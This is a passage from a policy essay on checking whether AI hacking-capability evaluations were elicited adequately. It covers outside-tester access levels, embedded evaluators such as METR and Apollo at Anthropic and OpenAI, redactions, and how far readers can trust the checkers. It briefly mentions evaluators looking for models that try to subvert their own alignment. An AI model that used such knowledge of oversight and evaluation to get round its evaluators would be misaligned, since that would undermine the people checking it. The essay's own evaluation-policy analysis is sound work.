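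A competition can prove that a published score was too low more easily than it can prove that one was high enough. If nobody beats the score, that may be because few people tried. Palisade invited nine startups that build hacking agents, and none accepted, though CAI's team got in touch unprompted. Petrov and Volkov suspect that such companies gain little from a place on a leaderboard because they have customers or other ways to prove themselves. Entrants also brought their own agents, so the results show what the best entry could do rather than the limit of any particular model.

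A publisher could adapt the idea by naming the model and offering a prize to anyone who solves more of the same tasks with it. Winners could submit their harnesses privately, which would reduce the risk of helping attackers. This would work for public benchmarks and widely available models, but not for a model with restricted access, such as Mythos Preview.

### Graded access for outside testers

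Developers can give selected testers access to a model that the public can't use. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things that testers need: the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, which they believe match the wording on "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice.

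| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black box: send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey box: also see some internal signals, such as the probability of each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White box: see all the internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the result |

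A developer can remove refusals for black-box (AL1) testers by giving them a helpful-only model and switching off the filters. Only AL3 lets testers fine-tune the model, which was the most effective method in *The Elicitation Game*. AL1 may therefore be enough to find easily fixable failures, but a claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill would need access closer to AL3.

Time may matter as much as access. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers usually get days rather than weeks, and that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A few days may be enough to repair a broken tool, but the team that raised the InterCode score from 40% to 92% needed five weeks.

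Disclosing "AL1, four days" would take only a few words, would not help an attacker, and would show readers that the testers could not have searched very hard. It would not show how well they used the time, so readers would still need a description of the work.

Developers have reasons to limit outside testers' access. A dishonest tester with a helpful-only model could use it in a real attack, and an evaluator that works for several companies might carry one company's methods to another. Supervising testers also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with controlled interfaces, records of what testers open, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated contact person. But confidentiality agreements could also restrict what testers tell the public, leaving readers still unable to judge whether elicitation was adequate.

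### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions.

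According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team has company equipment, workspace, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information and decides what belongs in each.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or their successors'. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry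 it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but considers the four assessors credible.

OpenAI describes the programme as covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so nobody seems to be assigned to check its cyber elicitation. The closest precedent is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which sets out a six-week review of the scope and quality of the company's internal alignment tests. A similar review of OpenAI's hacking tests could show whether elicitation was adequate, which a system card leaves open.

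METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large assessment from inside Anthropic, estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Although it wasn't about hacking, it shows how publication limits work in practice. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

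*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR also worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. That may be enough to estimate the pace of research, but to judge elicitation, an evaluator has to run the model, because the question is whether someone else could get more out of it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, warned in October that evaluators who test only the model may miss the effect of the harness.

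An embedded evaluator could give readers of Report B the evidence they lack about elicitation in a short statement: "We had the institute's harness and a helpful-only model for three weeks, and we raised the score from 40% to 43%. We know of no easy way to do much better. The publisher redacted our prompts, but this did not affect our conclusion." The statement needs to include the length of the visit, because the same gain after three days would be much weaker evidence that the original elicitation was adequate.

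### The objection that readers must then trust the checker

Critics answer that such a statement only moves the problem, because readers who couldn't verify the developer's work can't verify the evaluator's either. Anthropic partly concedes this. In a letter of 4 December to a House of Commons committee, White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, declined to provide the unredacted METR report but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

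Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't meaningfully independent, lacks the staff for the job and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

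The criticism of METR's authority seems correct. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can choose whom to admit and can send them away. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. The worry about staff may ease, since METR said in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, but the money does nothing about social ties.

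A checker can still give readers ways to test its honesty. The simplest is to disclose redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In November METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. Such statements are informative because they can be favorable or unfavorable. A checker that always reported full satisfaction would deserve less trust. Apollo Research similarly made its work at OpenAI conditional on being free to explain the limits of that work in public.

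Readers can also check whether a reviewer's criticism led to visible changes. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report broadly as the updated review anticipated. Anyone can compare these documents, but not the confidential material behind them.

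For elicitation, the best answer to the objection is a prediction that others can later test. If a checker declares that another team is unlikely to do much better on a set of tasks, a university group, a rival evaluator or a competition like Palisade's can try once the model is public. A checker whose predictions repeatedly fail will lose credibility, even if nobody sees its confidential notes. The results will usually come too late to affect that model's release, but readers can use them to judge how far to trust the checker's next declaration.

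This reply is weakest for the models that worry people most. A developer may restrict a model because of its hacking skills or never release it, and then few outsiders can try to beat the score. Government institutes such as AISI could act as a second team, but they too depend on the developer for access. Readers of a claim about such a model have to trust somebody, and declarations from two checkers who worked separately would give them more reason for trust than a declaration from one.
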